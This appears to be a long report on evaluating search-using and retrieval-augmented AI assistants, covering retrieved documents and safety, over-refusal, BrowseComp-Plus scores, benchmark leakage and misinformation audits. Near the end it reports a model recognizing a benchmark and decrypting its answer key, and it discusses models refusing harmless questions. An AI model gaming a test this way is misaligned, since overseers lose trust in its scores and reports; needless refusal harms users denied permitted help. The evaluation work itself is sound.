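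Indira Saravanan and Fraser used the same instruction in their three document conditions, so differences between random, on-topic and oracle articles can't come from the wording of the instruction. Their condition without documents had a different instruction, as in the earlier study. Comparing it with the random condition therefore gives the combined effect of providing documents and telling the models to use only those documents. That combination made all five models safer, partly because it led them to report missing information.

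An evaluator can separate these effects with a neutral instruction such as "Answer the question", which makes sense with or without documents.

| Keep the same | Change | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral instruction | None to random documents | Presence of documents |
| Instruction, number and length of documents | Random to on-topic documents | Relevance to the harmful subject |
| Instruction, number and length of documents | On-topic to oracle documents | Presence of the harmful answer |
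| Random documents | Neutral to "use only the documents" | Instruction, without relevant content |
| On-topic documents | Neutral to "use only the documents" | Instruction, with relevant content |

The last two rows may give different results. The instruction "use only the documents" gives the model a reason to decline every question when the documents are random, but may encourage it to answer when they are on topic. The evaluator needs a crossed design to detect any such interaction between instruction and content. An evaluation of a product should also test the product's actual instructions, because users will encounter those.

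### Harmless questions with harmful documents

Retrieved text can also make a model too cautious. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built the RagRefuse dataset to measure this. It pairs harmless and harmful questions with three, five or seven passages, some or all of which may be harmful. For example, a medical question about how to evaluate chest pain might come with two useful passages and one harmful one.

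Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, and Qwen1.5 7B refused 4.7%. Llama seldom refused when all the passages were harmless. It refused much more often as the number of harmful passages grew, and going from three passages to seven in the same kind of arrangement raised its refusal rate by roughly 20 to 25 percentage points. It was most likely to refuse questions about chemistry, followed by medicine and law.

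Only three of the 15 arrangements of passages were free of harmful text, so the 53.4% isn't an estimate of how often a real system would fail. It also doesn't separate unwillingness to answer from inability to answer. The prompt told the models to use only the passages, and the scoring counted a response as an over-refusal even if it only said that the question couldn't be answered. When every passage was harmful, there may have been no usable answer, and abstaining would have been reasonable. Repeating each question with a harmless passage that contains the answer, plus varying numbers of harmful ones, would avoid this problem.

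Qwen's low rate doesn't prove that it handled the passages better, because a model that rarely refuses anything would also have a low rate. Maskey and colleagues propose a remedy that adjusts the model's internal activity while it writes. This cut Llama's over-refusal rate to 4.3%, but the main results cover only harmless questions. Here too, an evaluator would need the refusal rate on harmful questions with the same passages to know whether the adjustment preserved safety.

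Harmful passages in a corpus make a model more likely to answer harmful questions unsafely, and they can also lead the same model to decline harmless ones. If an evaluator pools both kinds of question into a single refusal rate, the changes may cancel out and hide both problems.

### Relevance, answers and the mere presence of documents

An experiment in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) helps to settle the disagreement. The researchers gave eight open-weight models harmful requests along with real web pages, and GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). They varied the pages but kept the same instruction to read a page and answer from it.

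| Page | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| Unrelated to the request | 1.72 |
| On the subject, opposing the harmful act | 2.25 |
| On the subject, average of all pages | 2.66 |
| On the subject, enabling the act | 2.91 |

When models were given unrelated pages and told to use them, their responses were about as harmful as without retrieval. Pages on the subject made responses more harmful, even when the pages warned against the act. The harmful details in responses to these warnings were often absent from the page, so they must have come from the model's memory, as in Qwen's case. The pages also differed in length and style, so their stance may not explain the whole gap between 2.25 and 2.91.

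The best-supported finding across the studies is that a document with the harmful answer leads to more harmful responses than an on-topic document without it. This held for all five models when Indira Saravanan and Fraser supplied the articles. The effect of harmless on-topic documents varies more. They made most models less safe in the experiments of An and colleagues and of Nawal and colleagues, but only Qwen became clearly less safe on Indira Saravanan and Fraser's factual questions.

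The mere presence of documents is a poor explanation for the loss of safety, because unrelated documents did not cause it in either experiment that tested them with harmful requests. The drop that Yu and colleagues observed after a single document more likely came from the combination of that document, which was probably relevant, and the instructions for an assistant that searches. However, unrelated documents also give a model a reason to report missing information, which could hide a harmful effect of the instructions. None of these studies used a neutral instruction in every document condition, so the separate effect of the instructions is still unknown.

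How the text reaches the model also has some effect. When Nawal and colleagues pasted the same pages into the prompt, average harmfulness was 2.47, compared with 2.66 when the model fetched them with a tool. An evaluator who supplies saved documents to a model that normally fetches its own may slightly underestimate the risk.

The effects were usually smaller in closed models. Pages opposing the harmful act raised harmfulness by less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but by 0.39 and 0.61 points for two Gemini models. By the sample-size formula given earlier, about 90 questions per condition would be enough to detect a rise like Llama-3-8B's, from 0.3% to 9.2%, but detecting Claude 3.5 Sonnet's smaller rise, from 0.3% to 1.0%, would take about 2,000.

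## Assistants that write their own search queries

When a model that writes its own queries misses a document, the retriever may have ranked the document too low, or the model may have written a poor query or stopped searching too early. One question in the BrowseComp benchmark asks for the title of a publication by three authors, one of them an assistant professor in West Bengal, that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. Pasting the whole question into a search tool will probably find nothing useful, but a model that guesses the subject is food science and searches for that has a better chance with the same tool.

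When an assistant writes its own search queries, retrieval quality depends partly on the model. An evaluator who removes all differences in retrieval quality from a comparison also removes a skill that users depend on, but leaving them all in may credit the model for the quality of its developer's search engine.

### What the evaluator can keep the same

| Same for every model | What still affects the score |
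|---|---|
| Questions only | Each product's search engine, corpus and software, and everything the model does |
| Questions, corpus and search tool | The model's queries, how often it searches, how much of each result it sees, and how well it reads |
| Questions, corpus, tool and length of results | The model's queries, how often it searches and how well it reads |
| All of these and a limit on searches | How much the model finds per search, and how well it reads |
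| The retrieved documents themselves | How well the model reads and answers |

To find out whether one model bluffs more than another on the same evidence, the evaluator needs the exchange of saved documents described earlier, which is the last row. The other rows suit claims about how well a model searches. The limit on searches is the hardest setting to choose, because a limit of five favours a model that writes a few good queries, while a limit of 100 favours one that keeps trying. It therefore makes sense to test with both a low and a high limit.

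### How BrowseComp-Plus fixes the corpus

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Evaluators normally run it on the live web, where the corpus and ranking method change. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a version with a fixed corpus.

The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model each question together with its answer and told it to find web pages supporting every clue. It failed for 124 questions, and they dropped another 137 because they couldn't download all the pages. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the rest. They marked the text that supported each clue and looked for other pages where support was missing. This left 830 questions, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents each, of which 2.9 contain the answer.

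To make the search difficult, the researchers also added hard negatives to the corpus. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, and the researchers used the pages Google returned for those, about 76 per question. The finished corpus has 100,195 documents. Every model used a search tool that returned five documents per query, each cut to its first 512 tokens. After this cut, the answer was still visible in at least one document for 86.5% of questions.

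The corpus may slightly favour o3, one of the models tested. o3's searches produced the first set of evidence pages, so similar searches may find those pages more easily.

### Results for each model and retriever

The table shows results, in percent, with BM25 and with the embedding retriever Qwen3-Embedding-8B. "Evidence found" is the share of evidence documents that appeared in any of the model's searches. The figures without search come from a revised version of the paper by Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026).

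| Model | Correct: no search / BM25 / Qwen3 | Evidence found: BM25 / Qwen3 | Calibration error: BM25 / Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2 / 55.9 / 70.1 | 61.7 / 79.0 | 13.5 / 9.1 |
| o3 | 19.5 / 49.3 / 63.5 | 56.6 / 73.2 | 12.6 / 16.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 3.1 / 28.7 / 42.9 | 35.5 / 52.6 | 46.5 / 40.3 |
| Sonnet 4 | 1.7 / 14.3 / 36.8 | 21.3 / 47.3 | 29.8 / 24.5 |
| Opus 4 | 2.4 / 15.5 / 36.1 | 23.0 / 50.8 | 22.0 / 12.8 |
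| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 / 14.6 / 35.4 | 16.4 / 36.9 | 69.0 / 54.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 / 19.0 / 28.7 | 22.8 / 35.3 | 51.6 / 44.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 / 3.5 / 10.4 | 3.1 / 7.8 | 57.4 / 59.8 |

Comparing Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 using a different retriever for each could have given a badly wrong result. Opus 4 scored 15.5% with BM25, and Sonnet 4 scored 36.8% with the embedding retriever, a gap of 21 points. With the same retriever, their scores are within about one point of each other.

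Even a test that uses the same retriever for every model can be misleading. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT-4.1 by 4.5 points with BM25 but lost to it by 6.7 points with embeddings. With 830 questions, the margins of error on these gaps are roughly 3.6 and 4.5 points, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini also searched less than GPT-4.1 with both retrievers, which may have limited how much it gained from the better one.

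Calibration also depends on the retriever. Replacing BM25 with the better, embedding-based retriever reduced Opus 4's calibration error from 22.0% to 12.8% but raised o3's from 12.6% to 16.8%. An evaluator using BM25 would conclude that o3 is better calibrated than Opus 4, and one using embeddings would conclude the opposite. The measure doesn't show whether o3 became overconfident or underconfident. With no search, Opus 4 got 2.4% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 12.0%, so poor search results made its confidence less reliable than having none.

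### The model's share of the search

With each full question as a single query, BM25's top five results contained 1.2% of the evidence documents. With the same retriever, GPT-5 found 61.7% by searching about 23 times per question, while Qwen3-32B found 3.1%. Retrieval recall in a test like this depends on both the model and the retriever, so an evaluator shouldn't report it as a property of the retriever alone.

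Chen and colleagues also gave two models all the evidence documents directly. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of questions correctly and Qwen3-32B 83.3%, compared with 35.4% and 10.4% when they had to search. The two models are therefore much closer at reading evidence than their search scores suggest. For 50 questions, Qwen's errors came from documents too long for its input. When it had to search, Qwen did so less than once per question on average, even though it was instructed to use the search tool.

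The paper treats GPT-4.1's oracle score as evidence of how much a perfect retriever would help. But in the oracle condition, the model also didn't have to write queries, and documents weren't cut to 512 tokens. Keeping the search tool but letting the model open whole documents raised GPT-4.1's score from 35.4% to 43.6%, and Qwen's only from 10.4% to 11.7%. In the revised version, reranking the top 20 results raised GPT-4.1's score to 47.1%. The rest of the gap to the oracle score comes from the retriever and the model together, and the experiment can't separate their contributions.

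A model's reasoning effort setting can matter more than the retriever. At low effort, gpt-oss-20B searched about twice per question and scored 13.4% with embeddings. At high effort, it searched 27 times per question and scored 21.1% with BM25. A report that names the model and retriever but omits this setting leaves out much of what explains the score.

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested the wording of queries more directly in *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*. Before each search, gpt-oss-20B writes reasoning about what it still needs to find. The researchers added this reasoning to the query and left the retriever and corpus unchanged. The share of evidence found rose from 42.9% to 47.8% and accuracy from 32.9% to 36.1%, with slightly fewer searches. Each figure comes from a single run, and the accuracy gain on its own could be due to chance, but both measures also improved on two translated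 versions of the corpus.

Finding evidence doesn't guarantee that a model will use or cite it. With the embedding retriever, Opus 4 and gpt-oss-120B found similar shares of the evidence, but gpt-oss's accuracy was 6.8 percentage points higher. Opus cited 72% of the evidence documents it had retrieved, compared with 56% for gpt-oss. A user who wants to check the sources might prefer Opus even though it was right less often.

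### How closely a fixed corpus resembles the web

The corpus of 100,000 documents is tiny compared with the web, and it contains the evidence for every question. To check whether size mattered, Chen and colleagues added a large collection of educational web pages, which increased the number of documents about 98-fold. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with embeddings but rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25.

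The researchers conclude that a larger corpus doesn't change the ranking of the retrievers. This held for both models they tested, but for Qwen3-32B the gap between the retrievers shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. Both models are weak and rarely search more than twice, so the results may not hold for a model that searches 20 times. A fixed corpus can show which model or retriever does better under the same conditions, but it is less reliable for predicting how large the difference will be in a product.

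GPT-5 scored 59.9% when it searched the live web with Google's search service. That is closer to its score with BM25 than with embeddings.

### Newer scores and missing details

The models in the table are from 2025, and newer ones do much better. With the same embedding retriever, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.0% in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, almost twice Sonnet 4's score. Lu and colleagues measured 64.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. On the live web, Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* list gives 92.2% for four GPT-5.6 Sol agents working in parallel. That list mixes models on their own, models with browsing and complete research agents, so many of its scores are for whole systems rather than models alone.

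Tevatron's *BrowseComp-Plus Leaderboard* names the model and retriever for each entry, but even this isn't enough to identify what produced a score. It lists gpt-oss-120B at high reasoning effort twice with each retriever:

| Date of entry | BM25: correct / searches | Qwen3-Embedding-8B: correct / searches |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 29.2% / 19 | 44.1% / 18 |
| December 2025 | 43.6% / 47 | 57.0% / 42 |

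The scaffold column is blank. Something made the model search more than twice as often, which raised its BM25 score about as much as switching to the better retriever did in August. Someone who compared the December BM25 entry with the August embeddings entry would conclude that the retriever hardly matters.

The choice of judge has a smaller effect. GPT-5 with embeddings scores 70.1% when GPT-4.1 grades the answers and 71.7% when Qwen3-32B does. The highest score in Tevatron's published results is 80.0%, from GPT-5-mini with an openJiuwen search system that needed only six searches per question. GPT-5-mini is smaller than GPT-5, so the high score is probably due mostly to the search system.

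### Searching without an index

*Beyond Semantic Similarity* also describes agents that use no retriever. The model searches the files with ordinary terminal commands such as grep, which finds exact patterns of text. There is no ranking or top five, so the model does almost all of the retrieval itself, deciding which words to look for, which files to open and how much of each to read.

On the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.0% with a terminal and 69.0% with the embedding retriever, and the terminal version cost $1,016 rather than $1,440. For 142 of the 176 questions that only the terminal version answered correctly, the embedding retriever had already returned at least one document containing the answer, so better ranking would not necessarily have helped.

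The 11-point gain is not purely the effect of removing the retriever. The terminal version ran in Claude Code, a more elaborate scaffold than the benchmark's standard software. A smaller experiment used GPT-5.4 nano in a simple scaffold on 100 questions:

| Search method | Correct |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 32% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 45% |
| grep and reading files | 61% |
| All terminal commands | 73% |

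With access to all terminal commands, the model found an average of 28% of the documents containing the answer, compared with 57% for the embedding retriever. It still answered far more questions correctly, apparently because it examined the documents it found more closely. An evaluator who compared the two methods by recall would therefore have chosen the one that produced fewer correct answers.

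The advantage may disappear in a large corpus. When the researchers doubled the corpus to about 200,000 documents, the Sonnet 4.6 version's accuracy on a sample of 100 questions fell by 13.6 points, and commands per question rose from 39 to 87. With 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%.

### Evidence in another language

Lu and colleagues kept the English questions from BrowseComp-Plus and translated the evidence documents. In the first version, all the evidence for a question is in the same language, one of 12. In the second, they assigned each document a language at random. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the first version and with the original corpus. All models searched with Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

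| Model | Search: original / translated | Oracle: original / translated |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 32.9 / 11.9 | 90.4 / 77.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 38.1 / 15.2 | 94.7 / 85.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 38.6 / 18.0 | 93.9 / 89.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.7 / 42.3 | Not reported |

Translation lowered gpt-oss-120B's score by 23 points when it had to search and by 9 when it didn't. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from finding the evidence, although reading it in another language is also harder. Calibration also worsened, with DeepSeek's error rising from 11.9% to 19.4%. If a company tests an assistant in English and then gives it a corpus in several languages, the assistant's honesty scores could change even though the model hasn't.

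The test may exaggerate the loss because only the evidence documents were translated. The hard negatives stayed in English, so an English query matches them more easily than it matches the evidence. A corpus entirely in Japanese, for example, would not have given the hard negatives this advantage.

### Searching for an answer the model already suspects

A model with a good memory can guess the answer first and then search for confirmation. To measure this, *LiveBrowseComp* traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model tested, more than half of the queries took that information from the model's own reasoning rather than from a retrieved document. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it less than a third of the time.

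The researchers then removed all the supporting documents from the BrowseComp-Plus corpus and left the hard negatives in. With a search tool over this corpus, six models answered an average of 6.2% of questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1% without any tool. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The paper concludes that fruitless searching leads models away from correct answers they already had.

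If a model has a tentative answer, searches for support, finds none and declines to answer, this scoring counts the response as a failure, even though declining may be the most honest response. Counting wrong answers and abstentions separately would show how much of the drop was harmful.

Benchmarks can reduce the role of memory by asking about new facts. Each of the 335 questions in *LiveBrowseComp* depends on something published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built, and every model scored below 2% on them without search. GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% with search, compared with 72.1% on BrowseComp. People with a search engine solved 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions and 30% of the BrowseComp questions, so the new set doesn't seem inherently harder. It will become easier for models as these facts enter their training data.

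BrowseComp-Plus can't rule out answers from memory in the same way. GPT-5 and o3 answered 26% and 20% of its questions without searching, far more than the other models in the table. Chen and colleagues suggest that the two models may have been trained on BrowseComp.

### Finding the benchmark's answers online

On the live web, an agent can also find the test itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three kinds of leak and detect each one differently:

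| Leak | How the researchers detect it |
|---|---|
| Search results point to a benchmark or exam site | Match web addresses against known patterns |
| A page contains the question or its specific source text | Find the longest stretch of text shared with the question |
| A page contains the question and its answer | A language model judges whether the page gives the answer away |

In tests on six medical benchmarks, the open-weight search agent Tongyi Deep Research came across leaked answers for about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set based on Indian medical entrance exams, and for 1% to 8% in the others. In one case, the agent found the answer on a homework-help site and dropped its own reasoning to adopt it.

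How much this inflates a score depends on whether the agent would have been right anyway. If c is the share of questions with a leaked answer, the inflation is

$$c\,(a_{\text{leak}}-a_{\text{clean}})$$

where a_leak is the agent's accuracy on those questions with the leak and a_clean is what its accuracy on the same questions would have been without it. On MedMCQA, the published figures give an accuracy of about 95% on the questions with leaked answers and 85% on the rest. If the two groups were equally difficult, the inflation would be 0.24 × 10, or about 2.4 points.

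The paper reports inflation of up to 4% on 149 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This appears to be the difference between the agent's accuracy on all the questions (24.8%) and on those where its searches never pointed to a benchmark site (20.8%). But the agent found leaked answers to only three of the questions, which can't have added more than two points. The rest of the gap may reflect chance or a difference in difficulty, since the paper also finds that links to a benchmark site don't reliably help without the answer.

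Leaked answers can turn up often in searches without raising the score much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so search added only two points, including any gain from leaks. On a harder test, the same rate of leaks could have raised the score much more.

The corpus affects which benchmarks' answers leak. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search curated medical sources, found no leaked answers on MedQA but had a 78% leak rate on PubMedQA, whose questions come from articles in one of those sources.

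The detectors also miss some cases. On one benchmark, the method for detecting leaked answers found 83.3% of the leaks that human labelers had identified and raised no false alarms. On MedQA, people checked only the cases it had flagged and confirmed 94.85% of them, so the number of missed leaks is unknown. For commercial agents, the researchers could see the pages visited but not the full search history.

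A model that can search the web may find a benchmark's answers even when they are encrypted. During a BrowseComp test, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark and decrypted its answer key, according to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026). Anthropic later found 11 solutions in its multi-agent test that the model had reached in unintended ways. It blocked the sources of the leaks and reran those questions. The model still got eight right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Rerunning the questions gives a fairer estimate of the model's ability than marking all 11 wrong, which would have lowered the score by about 0.9 points.

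In an alignment evaluation, a model's attempt to find the answer key matters more than the small effect on accuracy. A model that does this when it recognizes a test may also behave differently in a test of honesty or refusal, where the published material often describes the responses that graders reward. Evaluators should therefore record these attempts as results, as well as correcting the score.

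A fixed corpus makes leaks easier to prevent because the evaluator can search every document for the test questions beforehand. The evaluator still has to keep the answers out of reach of the agent's other tools. In the terminal experiments, the researchers blocked access to the folder containing the benchmark's data, since an agent that can run grep on a corpus could otherwise run it on the answers.

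## Auditing products that search the live web

An outside auditor of a commercial assistant can't hold the corpus constant or swap the retriever. The developer chooses the search engine, the ranking method and the instructions, and can change them without notice, while the web changes every day. The auditor sees only the question, the answer and usually some links. With these, the auditor can establish what a product told people on a given day and compare products on the same questions. Several audits of news and election answers show that it is much harder to explain why a product's answers differ a year later.

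### NewsGuard's audits, a year apart

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, began auditing leading chatbots every month in 2024. According to its *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts choose ten false claims from the news and ask each chatbot about every claim in three ways: as a neutral user, as someone who assumes the claim is true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation. Ten chatbots therefore give 300 responses. A response that refutes the claim is a debunk, and one that declines to judge is a non-response. A response that repeats the claim counts as misinformation, even if it also urges caution.

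NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots' non-responses fell from 31% to 0% between August 2024 and August 2025, while repeated false claims rose from 18% to 35%. Debunks, which make up the remaining responses, rose from 51% to 65%. A NewsGuard press release (2025) also gives a broader failure rate, which counts both non-responses and false claims and fell from 49% to 35%. Subtracting the false-claim rate from the debunk rate, much as Jackson and colleagues' index does, gives 33 points for the first year and 30 for the second. Whether the chatbots got worse depends on how bad a non-response is compared with a false answer.

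The broader rate can also mislead in comparisons between products. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53% of the time, against 24% for ten Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, which may reflect censorship. The gap therefore isn't evidence that they repeat falsehoods twice as often.

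At least five things changed between the two Augusts:

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Older, such as ChatGPT-4 | Newer, such as ChatGPT-5 |
| Web search | Less common | Widespread |
| Willingness to answer | Declined 31% of prompts | Answered every prompt |
| False claims tested | Ten from that month's news | Ten from that month's news |
| Pages available to search | Hoaxes and fact checks of 2024 | Hoaxes and fact checks of 2025 |

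These changes happened over the same period, so we can't tell from the totals how much each contributed to the rise, including how much came from answering more prompts. In August 2024 the chatbots answered 69 of every 100 prompts and repeated the false claim in 18 of them, or 26% of their answers. If they had answered the other 31 and repeated the claim equally often, the overall rate would have been 26% instead of 18%, so willingness to answer would account for 8 of the 17 points. But they may have declined the prompts on which they were most likely to go wrong. If they would have repeated the claim on 55% of those, willingness to answer would account for the entire rise.

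NewsGuard attributes the rise to a tradeoff: as chatbots gained real-time search, they stopped declining to answer and began drawing on "a polluted online information ecosystem", which Russian operations and others deliberately fill with false stories. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes how Microsoft's Copilot stopped citing the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites, and began citing the network's social media posts instead. Six of the ten chatbots also repeated a fabricated remark attributed to Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament. These examples indicate that propaganda can reach answers through search, but they don't show how many of the roughly 105 false responses in August 2025 arose that way.

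Perplexity fits the explanation poorly because in August 2024 it was already a search product and debunked every claim, so it wasn't declining any. A year later it repeated false claims in 14 of 30 responses. Something else must have changed, such as its model, its search results or the difficulty of the claims. Claude's rate didn't change, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), and Gemini's rise from 7% to 17% is three more responses out of 30.

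The choice of month matters as well. These are percentages of responses:

| Audit | False claim repeated | Non-response | Debunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30 | 29 | 41 |
| August 2024 | 18 | 31 | 51 |
| November 2024 | 26.7 | 17.7 | 55.7 |
| December 2024 | 40.3 | 21.7 | 38 |
| July 2025 | 20 | 5 | 75 |
| August 2025 | 35 | 0 | 65 |

NewsGuard (2024) launched the series in July 2024. Comparing that audit with the one from July 2025 would show false claims falling by ten points and non-responses by 24. In NewsGuard's *December 2024 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), the false-claim rate is almost 14 points higher than in the November 2024 audit, although non-responses also rose. Of the 17-point change in the false-claim rate between August 2024 and August 2025, 15 points could equally be described as the change from July to August 2025 alone.

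NewsGuard itself attributes some of these swings to the news. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests that July's low rate may reflect a shortage of breaking news, whereas in June events had moved faster than the fact checks chatbots could find. NewsGuard's September 2024 audit similarly attributes a good month to claims that other outlets had widely debunked. Each audit uses ten claims, so two that nobody has debunked yet could raise the rate by up to 20 percentage points.

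Retesting the old claims wouldn't solve this problem, because fact checks have usually appeared since. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* gives this as one reason later replications produce different results. An auditor using the live web therefore can't keep both the claims and their freshness the same from one audit to the next.

Comparisons within one month are more reliable, since all the chatbots were tested on the same claims and had the same web to search. In August 2025, Claude repeated false claims in 3 of 30 responses and Inflection's Pi in 17. That is good evidence of a difference between the two products that month, though not of a difference between their models. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data to AI companies and now offers its own AI news product. Outside researchers therefore have good reason to ask for its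 prompts, which it shares on request.

### Chatbots against search engines

A chatbot's error rate is easier to interpret when compared with what the user would otherwise have found. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026, made this comparison with NewsGuard's help. The testers took 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. In mid-July they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines. One leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all the chatbots corrected the premise.

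A response counted as a debunk if it answered correctly or challenged the premise at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. A response that did only some of these counted as muddled, and one that did none counted as a complete failure. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time on average.

NPR compared the chatbots with search engines by how often each failed to challenge the narrative at all. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. This standard is lenient, because one good link is enough to pass even if the user never opens it. The chatbots still failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the ordinary links.

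The result for summaries combines Google's, which usually debunked the narratives, with Bing's, which usually didn't. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions and Bing for fewer than 15, so the two scores cover different sets of questions and Bing's rests on a small sample. The summaries may also use different models, searches and instructions from the chatbots, and the test can't separate the effects of these differences.

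The contrast between NPR's encouraging result and NewsGuard's alarming one may come largely from the choice of prompts, since NPR left out those designed to produce misinformation. VOA, the US international broadcaster, reported that such prompts produced about 70% of the falsehoods that chatbots repeated in NewsGuard's 2024 tests. If that share still held in August 2025, NewsGuard's neutral and leading prompts would have produced about 32 false responses out of 200, or 16%. In NPR's test, about a quarter of responses were muddled or failed completely. The two tests used different claims and scoring, so these figures can't show whether chatbots improved or declined.

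The scoring rules differ most on answers that mix truth and falsehood. Meta AI was asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and added in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation. NPR's rules allow for such a muddled response, but NewsGuard's monthly audit would count it as misinformation.

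Both tests also included only false claims, so a chatbot that denied everything would have scored perfectly. An auditor should mix in surprising but true claims from the same week.

NPR collected the links as well as the answers. State-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed responses than in its successful ones. Those sources may have caused the failures. Reliable outlets may also have ignored the harder narratives, which would leave mostly state media to cite and make a correct answer less likely with any model. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, a digital persuasion researcher at the University of Zurich, that found more inaccurate answers where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

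The links don't include everything the model received either. NPR also describes research at Washington University in St. Louis that found the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. Google replied that it may run several related searches in the background for a summary and combine their results. An unsupported claim could therefore come from the model's memory or from a page the user never sees.

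### Before and after a fact check

In an analysis published in August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tried to observe the effect of a change in the corpus. From February, its reporters asked several models a neutral question about each claim just before publishing a fact check of it, then asked again afterwards. They used three Gemini models, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4.

Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in five months, 33 before publication and six after. Each is an entry in a list of cases and can cover up to four models. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so the list can't be used to calculate an error rate. Most of the errors concerned images and videos, such as an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair window that several models accepted as real. In some cases, models mistook real material for fake. Gemini 3.1 Pro called genuine footage of a 2020 market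 fire AI-generated, and repeated the mistake after the fact check appeared.

The repeat questions are more informative about retrieval. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right after publication, and in other cases Grok and a Gemini model cited Full Fact's article. But two Gemini models were still wrong about a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission. Grok corrected an invented quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, then wrongly said he was not the mayor of New York.

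A citation of the new article is good evidence that it reached the model. A correction alone is weaker, because answers vary between runs. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer half the time whatever is on the web. Half of its initial errors will then seem to correct themselves when a reporter asks again. Asking each question several times before publication would reveal this. A second set of claims, asked about on the same dates but not yet fact-checked, would also allow a correction for changes in the product:

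$$\text{effect}=(\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{checked}}-(\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{unchecked}}$$

If correct answers rose from 60% to 80% for the checked claims and from 60% to 70% for the others, the fact checks would account for an estimated 10 points of the 20-point rise. This assumes that the two sets would have changed equally without the fact checks, which is more plausible if their claims are similar in age and prominence.

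### Developer interfaces and consumer products

Full Fact tested the models through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let developers send questions to a model from their own software. An API may leave out the instructions, filters or search settings of the consumer product. OpenAI objected that the test did not reproduce the usual ChatGPT experience, and that Full Fact had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images or videos. Google objected that some of the Gemini models were out of date, and said the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims.

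Google's retest doesn't isolate the effect of the interface, though, because the date and the available evidence had also changed. It took place after Full Fact had contacted the company, and by then Full Fact's articles were online.

The objection is sound, and Google had made it before, according to *AI chatbots not ready for election prime time, study shows* (2024). Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* gives an example from the 2024 campaign. When its reporters put a handful of voting questions to the consumer versions of Meta AI and Gemini, they got stock answers that were uninformative but not inaccurate, unlike the answers from the APIs. The reporters had already shared the questions with the companies, so this comparison has a similar weakness to Google's. Anthropic also told the reporters that its election safeguards would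 reach the Claude chatbot before the API.

The interface also matters for interpreting a much larger test. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) describe it in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, which covers 151,872 answers from seven products, across 63 close races in the US midterm elections. The questions came from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they are more typical of what real users ask than questions about obscure propaganda. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have had consequences such as a missed deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

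The announcement of these results doesn't specify whether Claude's answers came from its website or its API, so the error rate may not be the one that ordinary users experience. Asking the same questions through both interfaces on the same day, and publishing the paired results, would show how much the error rate differs between them.

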